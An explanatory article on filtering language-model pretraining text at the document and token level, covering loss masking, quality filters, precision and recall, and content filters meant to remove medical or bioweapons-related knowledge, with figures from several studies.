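# Filtering pretraining text by token and by document

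## Tokens, documents and what a training-data filter does

A training-data filter is a program that goes through the text gathered to train a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and keeps some of it from shaping the model. Developers build language models in stages, and the first stage, pretraining, uses enormous amounts of text, much of it from the public web. A good deal of that text is junk, such as menus, boilerplate and gibberish. Some of it is good text on a subject the developer wants the model to know little about, such as how to make a virus more infectious. Developers use filters against both. Filters usually keep or drop whole web pages, but a newer kind marks single words or parts of words and stops the model from learning those, while the rest of the page stays in training.

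Developers want to keep some knowledge out of a model during pretraining because refusal training (teaching a finished model to decline certain requests) and unlearning (further training meant to suppress what the model already knows) both leave the knowledge recoverable. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, cite a long series of attacks that bypassed refusals with clever prompts. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, note that anyone who has a model's weights (the numbers that make it up) can undo existing safeguards with at most a few hundred steps of further training.

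### Next-token prediction and the loss

Given a stretch of text, a language model produces a probability for every piece of text that might come next. The pieces are tokens. Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024), in *The FineWeb Datasets*, describe a token as typically a word or a part of a word, and a program called a tokenizer does the cutting. OpenAI's *How to count tokens with tiktoken* has a short example. Under cl100k_base, the tokenizer that OpenAI used for GPT-4 and that Rathi and Radford used for their own models, the sentence "tiktoken is great!" becomes six tokens:

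"t" · "ik" · "token" · " is" · " great" · "!"

Common words stay whole, with the preceding space attached, while the unusual name "tiktoken" splits into three tokens. The splits depend on the tokenizer; the one for GPT-4o mini produces "t", "ikt" and "oken". A fragment like "ikt" means nothing alone, so a filter that works token by token has to judge each token from the surrounding text.

Lecture slides from Vassar College (2025) describe pretraining in two steps. The developer takes a corpus of text, then trains the model to predict the next word at each position, adjusting its weights by gradient descent, which changes each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. Nobody has to label anything because the right answer is the word that occurs in the text, which makes training on trillions of tokens practical. But every next word then counts as a right answer, whether it belongs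 to a chemistry lesson, an insult or a cookie notice. If a developer wants the model to learn less of something, the obvious approach is to change which text it trains on.

The error has an exact form. For one token, the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A probability of 1 costs nothing, a probability of 0.5 costs about 0.69 (with natural logarithms), and a probability of 0.01 costs about 4.6. For a sequence of $N$ tokens, Lin, Gou and colleagues (2024), in *Rho-1*, write the loss as the average:

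$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log P(x_i \mid x_{<i};\theta)$$

Here $x_i$ is the $i$-th token, $x_{<i}$ is the sequence of tokens before it, and $\theta$ denotes the model's weights. The example sentence contributes six terms: one for "t" with nothing before it, one for "ik" given "t", and so on up to the exclamation mark given the five tokens before it.

Because the loss is a sum, a developer can strike out one term and leave the others alone. Lin and colleagues do this with an indicator. In slightly simpler notation than theirs, let $m_i$ be 1 for a token the model should learn to predict and 0 for a token it should not:

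$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{selected}}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{\sum_i m_i}\sum_{i=1}^{N} m_i\,\log P(x_i \mid x_{<i};\theta)$$

Token-level filtering requires little more than this. Dropping a whole document is like setting every $m_i$ in it to 0, except that the model never processes the document. A token filtered individually can stay in the input as context for the tokens after it.

The same loss can also be used to evaluate a finished model. A high average loss on medical articles that it never trained on means that it models medical text poorly. Rathi and Radford use the loss in this way, but only as a proxy for ability. Removing terms from the loss directly affects the quantity they then measure, which makes the method look better than it is, so they also test their largest models on medical questions.

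### Documents, scores and thresholds

In a web corpus, a document is roughly the text of one web page after software has removed the code and most of the menus. The pages usually come from Common Crawl, a public archive of website snapshots running since 2007. Albalak, Elazar and colleagues (2024) put its size at around 250 billion pages in *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models*. Penedo and colleagues turned 96 Common Crawl snapshots into FineWeb, an open corpus of 15 trillion tokens.

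Where a document begins and ends depends on how someone laid out a website. It can be a three-line product description or a forum thread in which forty people discuss their gardens and one discusses his heart medication. Developers often cut long pages into pieces that fit the length of text a model can take in at once, so the model does not always train on whole documents. Still, the document is the natural unit to sort, and most filters work at that level.

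No one can read 250 billion pages, so a program sorts them. Albalak and colleagues describe every such program as having two parts, one that gives each piece of text a number and one that uses the number to decide what to do with the text. A very crude filter counts the tokens and drops any text with ten or fewer. More often the number comes from a classifier, a model (usually a small one) that has learned from labelled examples to tell one sort of text from another. It outputs a score, such as the probability that a page is a Wikipedia article. The developer then picks a threshold, such as 0.9, and keeps only the pages that score above it. A content filter instead drops the text that scores too high. A token-level filter gives each token its own score.

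The developers of a filter must choose a threshold, and their choice can greatly change how much text remains. FineWeb-Edu is the part of FineWeb that a classifier rates as educational on a scale from 0 to 5. *GneissWeb* (2025), the paper behind a later web corpus, reports that FineWeb-Edu has 5.4 trillion tokens with a minimum score of 2 and 1.3 trillion with a minimum of 3, so raising the minimum by one point removes about three quarters of the tokens. The stricter version is the standard one, and developers still train on it. *EngGPT2* (2026), a report on an open model, lists it among the training data and reports that it discards about 92% of the original corpus.

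### Precision, recall and F1

A classifier can miss documents it should flag or flag documents it shouldn't, and a filter's users care about these two errors differently. Suppose a corpus holds 1,000 documents, 100 of them medical, and a developer wants to remove the medical ones. If the filter flags 120 documents and 90 of them are medical, it has missed 10 medical documents and wrongly flagged 30 others.

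Precision is the share of the removed text that was unwanted: 90 out of 120, or 0.75. Recall is the share of the unwanted text that the filter removed: 90 out of 100, or 0.90. In plain terms, thirty harmless documents are gone and ten medical ones got through. F1 combines the two figures into one. It is their harmonic mean, which the University of Vermont's *Precision, recall, F1* writes as

$$F_1 = 2\times\frac{\text{precision}\times\text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}}$$

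and which comes here to 1.35 / 1.65, or about 0.82. The ordinary average would have given nearly the same answer. The two part company when a filter is lopsided. A filter that flags all 1,000 documents has a recall of 1.0 and a precision of 0.10. The ordinary average is a respectable-looking 0.55, while F1 is 0.18.

Moving the threshold trades precision against recall. Suppose a stricter threshold makes the same filter flag only 60 documents, 57 of them medical. Precision rises to 0.95 and recall falls to 0.57. A looser threshold might flag 300 documents, including 99 of the 100 medical ones, for a precision of 0.33 and a recall of 0.99. F1 is about 0.71 in the first case and 0.50 in the second, so a developer who chooses the threshold by F1 will keep the original setting.

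F1 gives precision and recall equal weight, so whether it is a good guide depends on what the filter is for. In a review of the measure, Christen, Hand and Kirielle argue that a performance measure should match the objective. If the unwanted documents are instructions for growing a pathogen, missing ten may be much worse than losing two hundred harmless pages. O'Brien and colleagues reasoned similarly and deliberately over-filtered to miss as little as possible. Rathi and Radford set their main threshold where F1 peaks, as the fairest basis for a comparison.

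Published F1 scores also need careful interpretation because the target class varies. Penedo and colleagues report an F1 of 82% for FineWeb-Edu's classifier, but its target is the educational text to be kept, whereas a content filter's target is the text to be removed.

The other reason is that document-level scores don't measure how much harmless text a filter removes. On a test set of web pages, Rathi and Radford's document classifier reaches an F1 of 0.94 and their token classifier 0.89. The first score counts documents and the second counts tokens, each against its own set of labels, so the higher score doesn't mean that the document filter makes fewer mistakes. Suppose everyone agrees that a page is medical, but half the text on it is harmless. If a document filter drops the page, that counts as correct at the document level. Counted in tokens, half of what the filter removed was worth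 keeping, so its precision on that page is 0.5. The case for token-level filtering begins with this gap between the two measures.

### Forget and retain domains

The forget domain is the subject whose knowledge the developer wants to keep out of the model. The retain domains are the subjects the model should still know. Those most closely related to the forget domain need the most watching, since an imprecise filter damages the model's knowledge of them first. Rathi and Radford's goal is a model that performs close to an unfiltered one on the retain domains and as badly as possible on the forget domain.

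The study uses medicine as its forget domain and tracks biology most closely among the neighbouring domains. Medicine is a stand-in for dangerous knowledge, because the largest models in the study have 1.8 billion parameters (weights), which is too small to show any dangerous ability that a filter might remove but large enough to show medical knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues work closer to the real concern but also use a proxy. They test their models with WMDP-Bio, a public set of multiple-choice questions that experts wrote to be harmless in themselves but close to the knowledge someone would need for a biological weapon.

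Someone has to decide which topics belong to the forget domain, and any choice will leave some odd boundaries. Rathi and Radford based their list mostly on the topics in three medical question sets. It includes symptoms and treatments, the drug industry, medical devices, human physiology, virology and neurological disorders, but excludes psychiatry, epidemiology, healthcare policy, pregnancy and childcare. A page about Parkinson's disease therefore counts as medicine, while a page about depression does not, and a page on antidepressants is debatable. Precision and recall measure how well a filter matches the chosen list, so a filter can score well on both even if the boundary is in the wrong place.

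### Unit and aim

Training-data filters differ in their unit and their aim. The unit is what the filter removes, either whole documents or tokens within them. The aim is either to raise the model's general performance or to keep out a named kind of content. All four combinations of unit and aim exist. Discussions of filtering tend to conflate the two, but Albalak and colleagues treat them separately. They distinguish methods that change which pieces of text are in the dataset from methods that change what is inside a piece, for example by deleting lines. Their scheme has a separate entry for the purpose of the selection, such as better performance, lower cost or less toxicity.

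| | Aim: general quality | Aim: keeping out named content |
|---|---|---|
| **Unit: document** | FineWeb-Edu, which keeps pages that score as educational (Penedo and colleagues) | A filter that drops pages related to biological threats (O'Brien and colleagues) |
| **Unit: token** | Rho-1, which trains only on the tokens it scores as most useful (Lin and colleagues) | A filter that takes medical tokens out of training (Rathi and Radford) |

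The two aims can conflict. A quality filter favours clear, well-organised pages, including a page on how viruses mutate that a content filter may be meant to remove. Rathi and Radford met a mild form of this conflict. In early experiments they trained on ordinary FineWeb, and even their 1.8-billion-parameter models did badly on the relevant tests. They switched to FineWeb-Edu so that the models would see enough biomedical text to learn some medicine. Quality filtering had given that corpus a larger share of the material that their own filter would remove.

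Most experiments hold the filter's aim fixed and vary the unit. Rathi and Radford's document classifier and token classifier both target medicine, and they trained the two on the same 128,000 documents. Lin and colleagues filter only for quality, and compare training on selected tokens with training on every token of the same corpus. Changing both the aim and the unit would make the results hard to interpret, but these designs do not directly compare token filters with quality filters. When a token filter beats a document filter in Rathi and Radford's runs, it shows that removing medicine by token loses less biology than removing it by document. It gives no reason to think that a token filter could replace FineWeb-Edu's document-level filter, and every model in that comparison, filtered or not, trained on text that FineWeb-Edu's filter had already selected.

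## Document-level filters for quality and for dangerous content

Developers discard most web text because a program has scored it as low quality, not because anyone considers it dangerous. The program may apply hand-written rules, measure how predictable the text is, or run a trained classifier, and large pipelines apply several of these methods in sequence. Published filters for dangerous content are more recent and use much the same methods.

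### Hand-written rules

C4, one of the first large web corpora for language models, was filtered with a short list of rules. As Penedo and colleagues describe them, the rules remove every line that lacks closing punctuation or that mentions JavaScript or a cookie policy. They remove a whole page if it is very short or if it contains a curly bracket (usually a sign of computer code), "lorem ipsum" (the dummy text that web designers use), or any word from a list of "bad words". The bad-word rule made this early quality filter a crude content filter as well.

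DeepMind's filtering rules for its Gopher model apply to whole pages. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) explain two of them in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*. The repetition rule splits a page into lines, paragraphs and short runs of words, and drops the page if too many of these are duplicates. The stop-word rule requires at least two occurrences of very common words such as "the", "of" and "with", which almost any English paragraph contains but a list of product codes does not. On a random sample of raw Common Crawl text, the repetition rule alone kept 45.3% of the tokens, and the stop-word rule alone kept 50.4%. Much of what the stop-word rule removes is probably foreign-language text, since a filter for English kept only 28.2% of the same sample.

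For years, people chose filter thresholds by looking at pages and guessing. Penedo and colleagues instead trained small models on differently filtered text and compared their benchmark scores. C4's punctuation rule gave the largest gain of any single C4 rule, but it removed about 30% of all tokens, so they left it out and kept the other rules, which together remove about 7%. They then computed more than 50 statistics on a better and a worse version of the same crawl and looked for values that were common only in the worse one. After testing, they kept three new rules, which remove a page if 12% or fewer of its lines end in punctuation, if at least 10% of its characters are in duplicated lines, or if at least 67% of its lines are shorter than 30 characters. Together these rules removed about 22% of the tokens and raised the overall benchmark score by about 1%.

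### Perplexity

A developer can also score a page with the loss from the previous section. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, $e^{\mathcal{L}}$. An average loss of 4 gives a perplexity of about 55, which means each token is, on average, as hard to predict as a random choice among 55 equally likely tokens. A loss of 6.5 gives about 665. Gibberish has high perplexity because it is hard to predict.

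CCNet, an early pipeline for Common Crawl, computes perplexity with an n-gram model trained on Wikipedia. The model predicts each word from the few words before it by counting how often such sequences occurred in its training text. The corpus that Penedo and colleagues describe keeps only the text with low perplexity under that model. This takes little compute and removes a lot of junk. But the score measures how closely a page resembles an encyclopaedia, so a useful answer on a plumbing forum may well score worse than a dull stub about a railway station.

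### Classifiers

Most current quality filters are classifiers. The developer usually trains a classifier to distinguish a small set of text that they consider good from a large set of ordinary web text, then scores the whole corpus with it and keeps the highest-scoring pages. For GPT-3, OpenAI used Wikipedia, books and web pages that Reddit users had linked to as the good text.

*DataComp-LM* (2024), the paper behind the DCLM corpus, used fastText, a very fast classifier that uses the words and pairs of adjacent words on a page but otherwise ignores word order. The classifier's examples of good text were an unusual choice. According to *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (2026), they combined OpenHermes 2.5, a synthetic set of instructions and answers for chat assistants, with the top-voted answers from a Reddit forum where people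 ask for simple explanations. The contrasting examples were a random sample of web text that had already passed rule-based filters. DCLM keeps the top-scoring 10% of documents.

A classifier trained on those two piles can learn to separate formats instead of good text from bad. *Prior-based Noisy Text Data Filtering* (2025) rebuilt the classifier and examined pages it gave a 0% chance of being high quality. Many were well-formed and informative, probably because news articles and other plain prose look like the web pile and not like questions with answers. The paper promotes a competing method, which is a motive to look for failures, but these follow directly from how the classifier was trained.

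FineWeb-Edu's classifier was trained on graded pages instead of two sets of example pages. Penedo and colleagues had Llama-3-70B-Instruct, a large open model from Meta, grade the educational value of 460,000 web pages. Running a model of that size over 15 trillion tokens would take far too much compute, so they trained a small model to imitate the grades. It turns each page into an embedding (a list of numbers that represents its content) and uses a linear formula to compute a score from the embedding. They rounded the scores to whole numbers before applying the minimum of 3, so a page with a raw score of 2.6 passes. The classifier's F1 of 82% measures agreement with Llama's grades and involves no human judgement.

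Scoring the whole of FineWeb this way took 6,000 hours on H100s, Nvidia's data-centre processors. *Ultra-FineWeb* (2025) estimates that fastText would take 1,000 hours to do the same job on one machine with 80 ordinary processors. Penedo and colleagues trained two 1.7-billion-parameter models on 350 billion tokens each, one on FineWeb and one on FineWeb-Edu, the text this filter kept. The FineWeb-Edu model scored 37% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, compared with 33% for the FineWeb model. On ARC, a set of school science questions, it scored 57%, compared with 46%.

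### One page through the pipeline

A hypothetical page on a university's outreach site explains, in 900 words of clear prose, how bird flu viruses adapt to mammals. It also has headings, a menu and a cookie notice. FineWeb's pipeline would handle it as follows.

1. An extraction program takes the text out of the page's code and discards most of the menu. What remains is 40 lines.
2. The web address is not on the blocklist of adult sites, and a language classifier gives the page 0.98 for English, where it needs 0.65.
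3. The Gopher rules find enough words, enough stop words and little repetition.
4. A search for near-duplicates compares the page with others in the same snapshot of the web. The method computes 112 numerical fingerprints from the page's five-word sequences, sorts them into 14 groups of 8, and treats two pages as duplicates if all 8 fingerprints in any group match. For two pages with a similarity of $s$, the chance of that is $1-(1-s^8)^{14}$, which is 77% at a similarity of 0.75 and 5% at 0.5. No copy turns up.
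5. The rules from C4 delete the line with the cookie policy.
6. Penedo and colleagues' own three rules find that 30 of the remaining 39 lines end in punctuation, that 8 are shorter than 30 characters and that none repeats. The page is now part of FineWeb.
7. The educational classifier gives it 3.7, which rounds to 4, and the page enters FineWeb-Edu as well.

FineWeb deduplicates each of its 96 snapshots separately, so a page that appears in many snapshots can end up in the corpus dozens of times.

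The pipeline's only checks on subject matter look for adult sites, so it never checked whether the page would help someone make a flu virus spread between people. The grading prompt for FineWeb-Edu, which *Adapting English Quality Classifiers for Multilingual LLM Pretraining Data Selection* (2026) reprints with small changes, gives a point for basic information on an educational topic, another for material suited to a school curriculum, and the fifth for outstanding teaching value. Advertising and disorganised writing count against a page. The reprinted criteria do not mention danger, and a clear page on virus adaptation meets them better than a muddled one.

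So a quality filter can raise the share of such text. Penedo and colleagues found that the model trained on FineWeb-Edu predicted academic papers and Wikipedia better than the FineWeb model did, and predicted 4chan and Reddit worse. They had tried to limit the preference for academic text by telling Llama to focus on grade-school and middle-school knowledge, so that it would not give top marks to research abstracts. That instruction probably lowers the grade of a laboratory protocol, but it would do little to lower the grade of a good explanation for beginners, which may be more useful to a novice.

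DCLM's classifier might reject the same page because it is an article rather than an answer to a question. The same content would probably score well if someone posted it on Reddit as a reply to "How does bird flu jump to mammals?", even though it would be just as hazardous.

### How well quality filtering holds up

Quality filters clearly improve benchmark scores at the scales where researchers usually test them. It is less clear whether they do so by finding good text, or whether the largest models need them.

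Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025) studied the recipe with two piles in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (first released as *The Data-Quality Illusion*). For each of five good piles, they trained a classifier to score a web corpus of 32 trillion tokens, then trained models of 350 million parameters on smaller and smaller top fractions of the corpus. Accuracy on the easier part of ARC generally rose as the filter became stricter. They also measured the loss on the good pile itself, which should have fallen with stricter filtering if the filter worked by selecting text that resembles the good pile. For most piles the loss fell at first and then rose, and in some cases the model trained with the strictest filter predicted the good pile worse than one trained on the unfiltered corpus.

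The explanation lies in what the classifier computes. An ideal classifier gives a page $x$ the score

$$s(x)=\frac{p_{\text{good}}(x)}{p_{\text{good}}(x)+p_{\text{web}}(x)}$$

where $p_{\text{good}}$ and $p_{\text{web}}$ say how likely such a page is in each pile. Suppose one kind of page has a likelihood of 6 in the good pile and 6 in the web pile, on some common scale, and another kind has 2 and 0.5. The first is three times as typical of good text, but it scores 0.5 and the second scores 0.8. A strict filter therefore keeps pages that are unlike the ordinary web, and it neglects the part of the good pile that does resemble the web. Nait Saada and colleagues argue that this helps, because the web-like part of a good pile tends to be its worst part.

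In one experiment, a model trained on a large high-quality set reached an accuracy of 50.1%. That set was web text, the top 20% of the corpus by resemblance to a smaller curated set. A classifier then selected text by reference to the large set, and a model trained on the top 1% after this second round reached 53.8%. The result shows that filtering twice can beat filtering once, at least for small models. Because both models trained on web text, it doesn't show that web text beats textbooks.

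They also tested whether the score orders text by quality. When they damaged documents by shuffling their tokens, models trained on cleaner mixtures mostly did better, even when tested on the dirtier ones. They did not find this pattern when they sorted text by classifier score. They conclude that the score mostly reflects style and subject, which is another reason not to expect it to carry information about harm.

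A strict filter leaves less text to train on. In *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions*, Fang, Pouransari and colleagues at Apple tested whether repeating the filtered text can make up for this. With suitable changes to the training recipe, up to ten passes over a heavily filtered corpus could beat a single pass over a corpus ten times larger that contains it. This held across compute budgets spanning several orders of magnitude. They conclude that filtering remains worthwhile as models grow.

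Mohri and colleagues reach nearly the opposite conclusion, that with enough compute it is best not to filter at all. They drew a sample of 670 million tokens from raw Common Crawl and made five filtered versions, using the English, repetition and stop-word filters, the full set of rules behind the RefinedWeb corpus, which left 13% of the sample, and the full DCLM pipeline, which left 2.1%. They then trained models of 15 million to 1 billion parameters on each version for many passes and measured the average loss on three other text collections. At the smallest size, the model trained on the raw sample never did as well as those trained on most of the filtered versions. At 330 million parameters and above, models trained on the raw sample did better than those trained on any of the five filtered versions, given enough training.

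Keeping 2.1% of 670 million tokens leaves only 14 million, which a run of 10 billion tokens repeats about 700 times, so we would expect the raw sample to win eventually. RefinedWeb is a better comparison because it leaves more text, and Mohri and colleagues used it to study larger samples. With a sample of 670 million tokens, a model with 1 billion parameters needed about one pass over the raw text to beat RefinedWeb. It needed three passes with 2 billion tokens and ten with 10 billion. Larger models needed fewer passes.

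Extending these trends to a full crawl of 240 trillion tokens, they estimate that raw text would overtake RefinedWeb at about $10^{30}$ floating-point operations (FLOP, the basic unit of computation). By their figures, that is about 2,000 times the compute of the largest known pretraining runs and ten times what one forecast expects by 2030. The estimate also extrapolates to 24,000 times the size of the largest sample they tested. They say that filtering still matters when compute is scarce, and they leave out duplicates, later training stages and the mixture-of-experts designs that many large models use.

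The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Fang and colleagues compare results after a fixed, moderate number of passes over the data, while Mohri and colleagues study how much a model can gain from a dataset with unlimited compute. For near-term training runs, quality filters look safe to use.

The case for content filters still stands, though Mohri and colleagues' results bear on it. They added documents with the words in random order to the training text, and this improved large enough models, apparently because related words such as "France" and "Paris" still occur together in a scrambled page. They did not test this with hazardous subjects. But if the result holds there, a developer can't assume that a large model learns nothing from garbled or badly written pages, and dropping the quality filter would let in more of them.

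### Anthropic's harm classifier

*Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes a content filter targeting information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, built at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models.

They tried six ways to score a document for harmfulness, including the five described here. The one that needed the least compute measured how densely a document mentions names from a list of dangerous substances and similar items. Another was fastText, trained this time on harmful and harmless text. A third compared a document's perplexity under two language models, an ordinary one and one trained on a lot of weapons text, and counted the document as harmful if its perplexity was much lower under the second. They also gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet written rules about what to flag, and they fine-tuned a much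 smaller model on labelled examples.

No labelled documents were available for testing, so Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote them. The harmless documents were its answers to harmless chemistry and biology questions from MMLU. The harmful ones were answers to questions from WMDP, which includes WMDP-Bio, written by a version of the model without refusal training. Sonnet with written rules reached an F1 of 0.96 on this test, and the small fine-tuned model reached 0.94. Sonnet was too expensive to run over a whole corpus, so the small model did the scanning, either alone or with a second, supporting method.

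F1 scores on the synthetic test set were a poor guide to how well the filters worked. The highest-scoring method, in which Sonnet rechecked what the small model had flagged, was useless as a filter. A model trained on the filtered data did slightly better on the weapons questions than one trained on unfiltered data. Chen and colleagues suspect that real web documents differ too much from the synthetic ones. Adding the list of names brought no consistent gain, and they settled on the small model alone.

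To measure the effect they trained pairs of models from scratch, one on unfiltered text and one on filtered text. They drew the filtered set from a larger pool so that both models saw the same number of examples. At a threshold of 0.939, accuracy on the WMDP questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, with an uncertainty of 0.4 points on each figure. They call this a 33% relative reduction, although the difference is only 2.9 points. The questions have four options, so a model that knows nothing still gets 25%, and only the part above 25% can count as knowledge. The share of it that survives is

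$$\frac{30.8-25}{33.7-25}=\frac{5.8}{8.7}\approx 0.67$$

so a third is gone. Subtracting chance is reasonable, but it makes the result sensitive to small errors. If both accuracies are off by 0.4 points in opposite directions, the reduction could be as low as 25% or as high as 41%. The unfiltered model also had little to lose. It stood less than nine points above guessing, and Chen and colleagues describe its size only as medium.

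Filtering did little harm to other abilities. Scores on MMLU, prose, code, chemistry and biology did not drop significantly at that threshold. Filters that were too strict hurt chemistry and biology the most. Mathematics results were noisier, with gains at some thresholds and losses at others.

### A blocklist and a classifier

O'Brien and colleagues published a far more detailed account of a content filter and released the models. They wanted a model that does badly on WMDP-Bio, and they needed a way to search over 400 million documents for the relevant text without using much compute. They filtered the documents in two stages.

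The first stage is a blocklist of about 6,000 terms. Llama 3.3 70B extracted them from 15,231 scientific papers that experts had marked as close to bioweapons knowledge, selecting technical terms that rarely occur in ordinary text, and then refined the list in a second round. A document with fewer than two of the terms passes without further review, as 91.58% of the pretraining documents did. This stage needs no GPU because looking up strings takes little compute.

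Documents with two or more blocklist terms can go on to a second stage, a classifier built on ModernBERT-Large, a small model for analysing text. The classifier's training set of 198,184 documents started from scientific papers. A classifier trained only on papers might have missed the same facts in a lecture or an exam, so O'Brien and colleagues had a language model rewrite papers as lecture transcripts, exams and articles. They also added about 75,000 real web documents that the blocklist had flagged and Llama had labelled.

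They trained models of 6.9 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens from DCLM, followed by 50 billion tokens of annealing, a final stage with extra instructional and specialist text. In each stage they applied either the blocklist alone, which removes every document with two or more of its terms, or the blocklist followed by the classifier. The blocklist alone removed 8.42% of the pretraining documents and 9.36% of the annealing documents. Adding the classifier reduced the annealing figure to 4.96%.

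Removing that many documents also removes ordinary science. In the annealing stage, O'Brien and colleagues replaced the removed documents with ones that the blocklist had caught but the classifier had cleared. These contain many biological terms but are presumably harmless, and they keep the share of scientific text about the same. The models trained on filtered data also made slightly more than one pass over their text, so that every model trained on 550 billion tokens.

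The version of the filter that needed the most compute applied both filtering stages throughout training and used $2.62\times10^{20}$ FLOP. Training one model took $3.14\times10^{22}$ FLOP, so the filter added 0.83%. Leaving the classifier out of the pretraining stage reduced this to 0.61%. In the version with both stages throughout, about half of the filter's compute was used to generate synthetic text with Llama for training the classifier. A developer does this only once and can spread the compute over later models.

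The table gives the scores before any attempt to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning. For the multiple-choice column, O'Brien and colleagues removed the items that three other models had all answered correctly without seeing the question. For the cloze column, they never show the model the options side by side. They compute the perplexity of each answer separately and count the answer with the lowest perplexity as the model's choice. Chance is 25% in both columns.

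| Filter in pretraining | Filter in annealing | WMDP-Bio, multiple choice | WMDP-Bio, cloze | MMLU | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 42.97% | 36.34% | 44.92% | 56.05% |
| Blocklist | Blocklist | 35.37% | 24.44% | 43.21% | 55.53% |
| Blocklist | Blocklist and classifier | 33.99% | 26.77% | 44.82% | 57.88% |
| Blocklist and classifier | Blocklist and classifier | 35.25% | 25.74% | 43.91% | 57.37% |
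| Blocklist and classifier | Blocklist | 36.75% | 25.19% | 43.16% | 56.22% |

Every filtered model scores at or near chance on the cloze questions but at least nine points above chance on multiple choice. Some of that margin is probably test-taking skill rather than knowledge of biology, because always picking the longest answer scores 46% on the full WMDP-Bio set. The same weakness may affect Chen and colleagues' figures, which also come from WMDP multiple-choice questions.

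The model filtered with the blocklist in pretraining and both stages in annealing lost 50% of its above-chance score on multiple choice and 84% on cloze, by Chen and colleagues' formula. These reductions are larger than Anthropic's 33%, but the models, questions and filter strictness all differ, so the comparison is weak evidence of which classifier is better. Circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a finished model's internal processing of harmful text, did slightly better than filtering on the multiple-choice questions and slightly worse on cloze.

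The filtered models kept their general ability. MMLU fell by at most 1.8 points, and the four-test average rose in three of the four filtered models. The rise isn't evidence that removing biology makes a model more capable, because most of the largest gain comes from LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, which went from 47% to 54%, and the replacement documents also changed the training mix. Differences of a point or two in either direction don't mean much here.

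The amount of text classed as dangerous depended heavily on the threshold. In their main runs with the classifier, O'Brien and colleagues dropped any document that scored above 0.0105, a probability of just over 1%. They also trained a model with the threshold at 0.5. At that setting, the two filtering stages removed 0.94% of the pretraining documents, a ninth of what the blocklist alone removes. The stages removed more than twice that share, 2.02%, of the annealing documents, which developers choose for their quality and specialist content.

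## Where unwanted text sits in a web corpus

Filtering by token has an advantage over filtering by document only if the unwanted text is scattered through pages that are partly or mostly about something else. If all the medical text on the web were on pages only about medicine, for example, a good document filter could remove it and lose nothing else. The simplest way to find out how scattered the text is is to count how much of it appears on pages about other subjects.

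### Medical tokens in FineWeb-Edu

Rathi and Radford ran their token classifier over documents from FineWeb-Edu and measured what share of each document's tokens it labels as medical. About 23% of the documents have no medical tokens, and 37% are more than 10% medical. The remaining 40% or so have some medical tokens, but no more than 10%. For example, a page about hydroponic farming from the classifier's training data discusses drought and saving water, then mentions in passing that sterile growing conditions keep *E. coli* and salmonella off the vegetables.

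Rathi and Radford's document classifier flags only 18% of documents. Even if all of those are among the 37% that are more than a tenth medical, at least 19% of documents are more than a tenth medical and still pass the filter. The filter also removes a lot of non-medical text, since only about half of the tokens in the flagged documents are medical according to the reference labels Rathi and Radford made for training their token classifier.

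The exact figures are uncertain. FineWeb-Edu favours educational pages, so an ordinary crawl probably has more pages with no medicine in them. Rathi and Radford also put the token classifier's error rate at 11% against the reference labels. If it wrongly flags one harmless token in 200, a harmless page of 1,000 tokens gets about five false flags and is left out of the 23%, so the true share of pages with no medical text is probably higher. These errors affect the 37% less, because a page needs many flagged tokens to pass the 10% mark.

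### A worked example

An invented corpus of ten 1,000-token documents shows why the distribution matters. Two documents contain 500 unwanted tokens each, three contain 100 each, and five contain none, for a total of 1,300. The table compares two document filters with a token filter that has an assumed precision and recall of 90%.

| Filter | Tokens removed | Unwanted tokens removed | Benign tokens lost | Recall | Precision |
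|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drop the two worst documents | 2,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 77% | 50% |
| Drop all five affected documents | 5,000 | 1,300 | 3,700 | 100% | 26% |
| Token filter | 1,300 | 1,170 | 130 | 90% | 90% |

To reach at least 90% recall, a document filter would have to drop four documents and lose the 2,800 benign tokens in them. The token filter loses 130 benign tokens.

The result depends heavily on the assumed 90%, though the token filter could be considerably worse and still do better than the document filter. Suppose it catches only 1,000 of the unwanted tokens, as many as dropping the two worst documents would remove. It then loses fewer benign tokens than the document filter as long as its precision is above 50%. The example also favours the document filters by assuming that they rank the documents perfectly. For medicine, 90% is close to the F1 of 0.89 that Rathi and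 Radford measured. The figure could well be lower for a subject that is harder to recognise from the surrounding words.

Dropping all five affected documents would remove the 130 unwanted tokens that the token filter leaves in the corpus, but it would also remove 3,700 benign tokens. A developer with text to spare and a very dangerous subject to remove might reasonably accept that loss.

The result also depends on how the unwanted tokens are spread across documents. If the same 1,300 tokens filled one whole document and 300 tokens of a second, dropping the first document would remove 77% of them without losing any benign tokens. Dropping both would remove all of them at a precision of 65%. A token filter would then have much less of an advantage. Rathi and Radford's counts suggest that medical text in FineWeb-Edu is closer to the scattered case.

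### What C4's word list removed

C4's bad-word rule is an older and much larger example of a filter that drops whole pages because of a few tokens. Its word list was originally meant to keep offensive words out of a search engine's suggestions. The list includes slurs and pornographic terms, but also the word "sex".

Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, compared C4 with a version built without this rule. The rule removed about 8% of the documents (from 395 million to 365 million) but 21% of the tokens (from 198 billion to 156 billion). The removed documents averaged about 1,400 tokens, more than three times the average of those that stayed.

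The likely reason is that a long page has more chances to contain a listed word. If each token has a probability $p$ of being on the list, a page of $n$ tokens contains at least one listed token with probability $1-(1-p)^n$. If $p$ is one in 10,000, that probability is about 4% for a page of 427 tokens, the average in C4, and 13% for a page of 1,400. Words cluster by subject, so the formula is only a rough guide. Still, any rule that drops a page for a single listed token will tend to remove long pages, even when the rest of the page is harmless.

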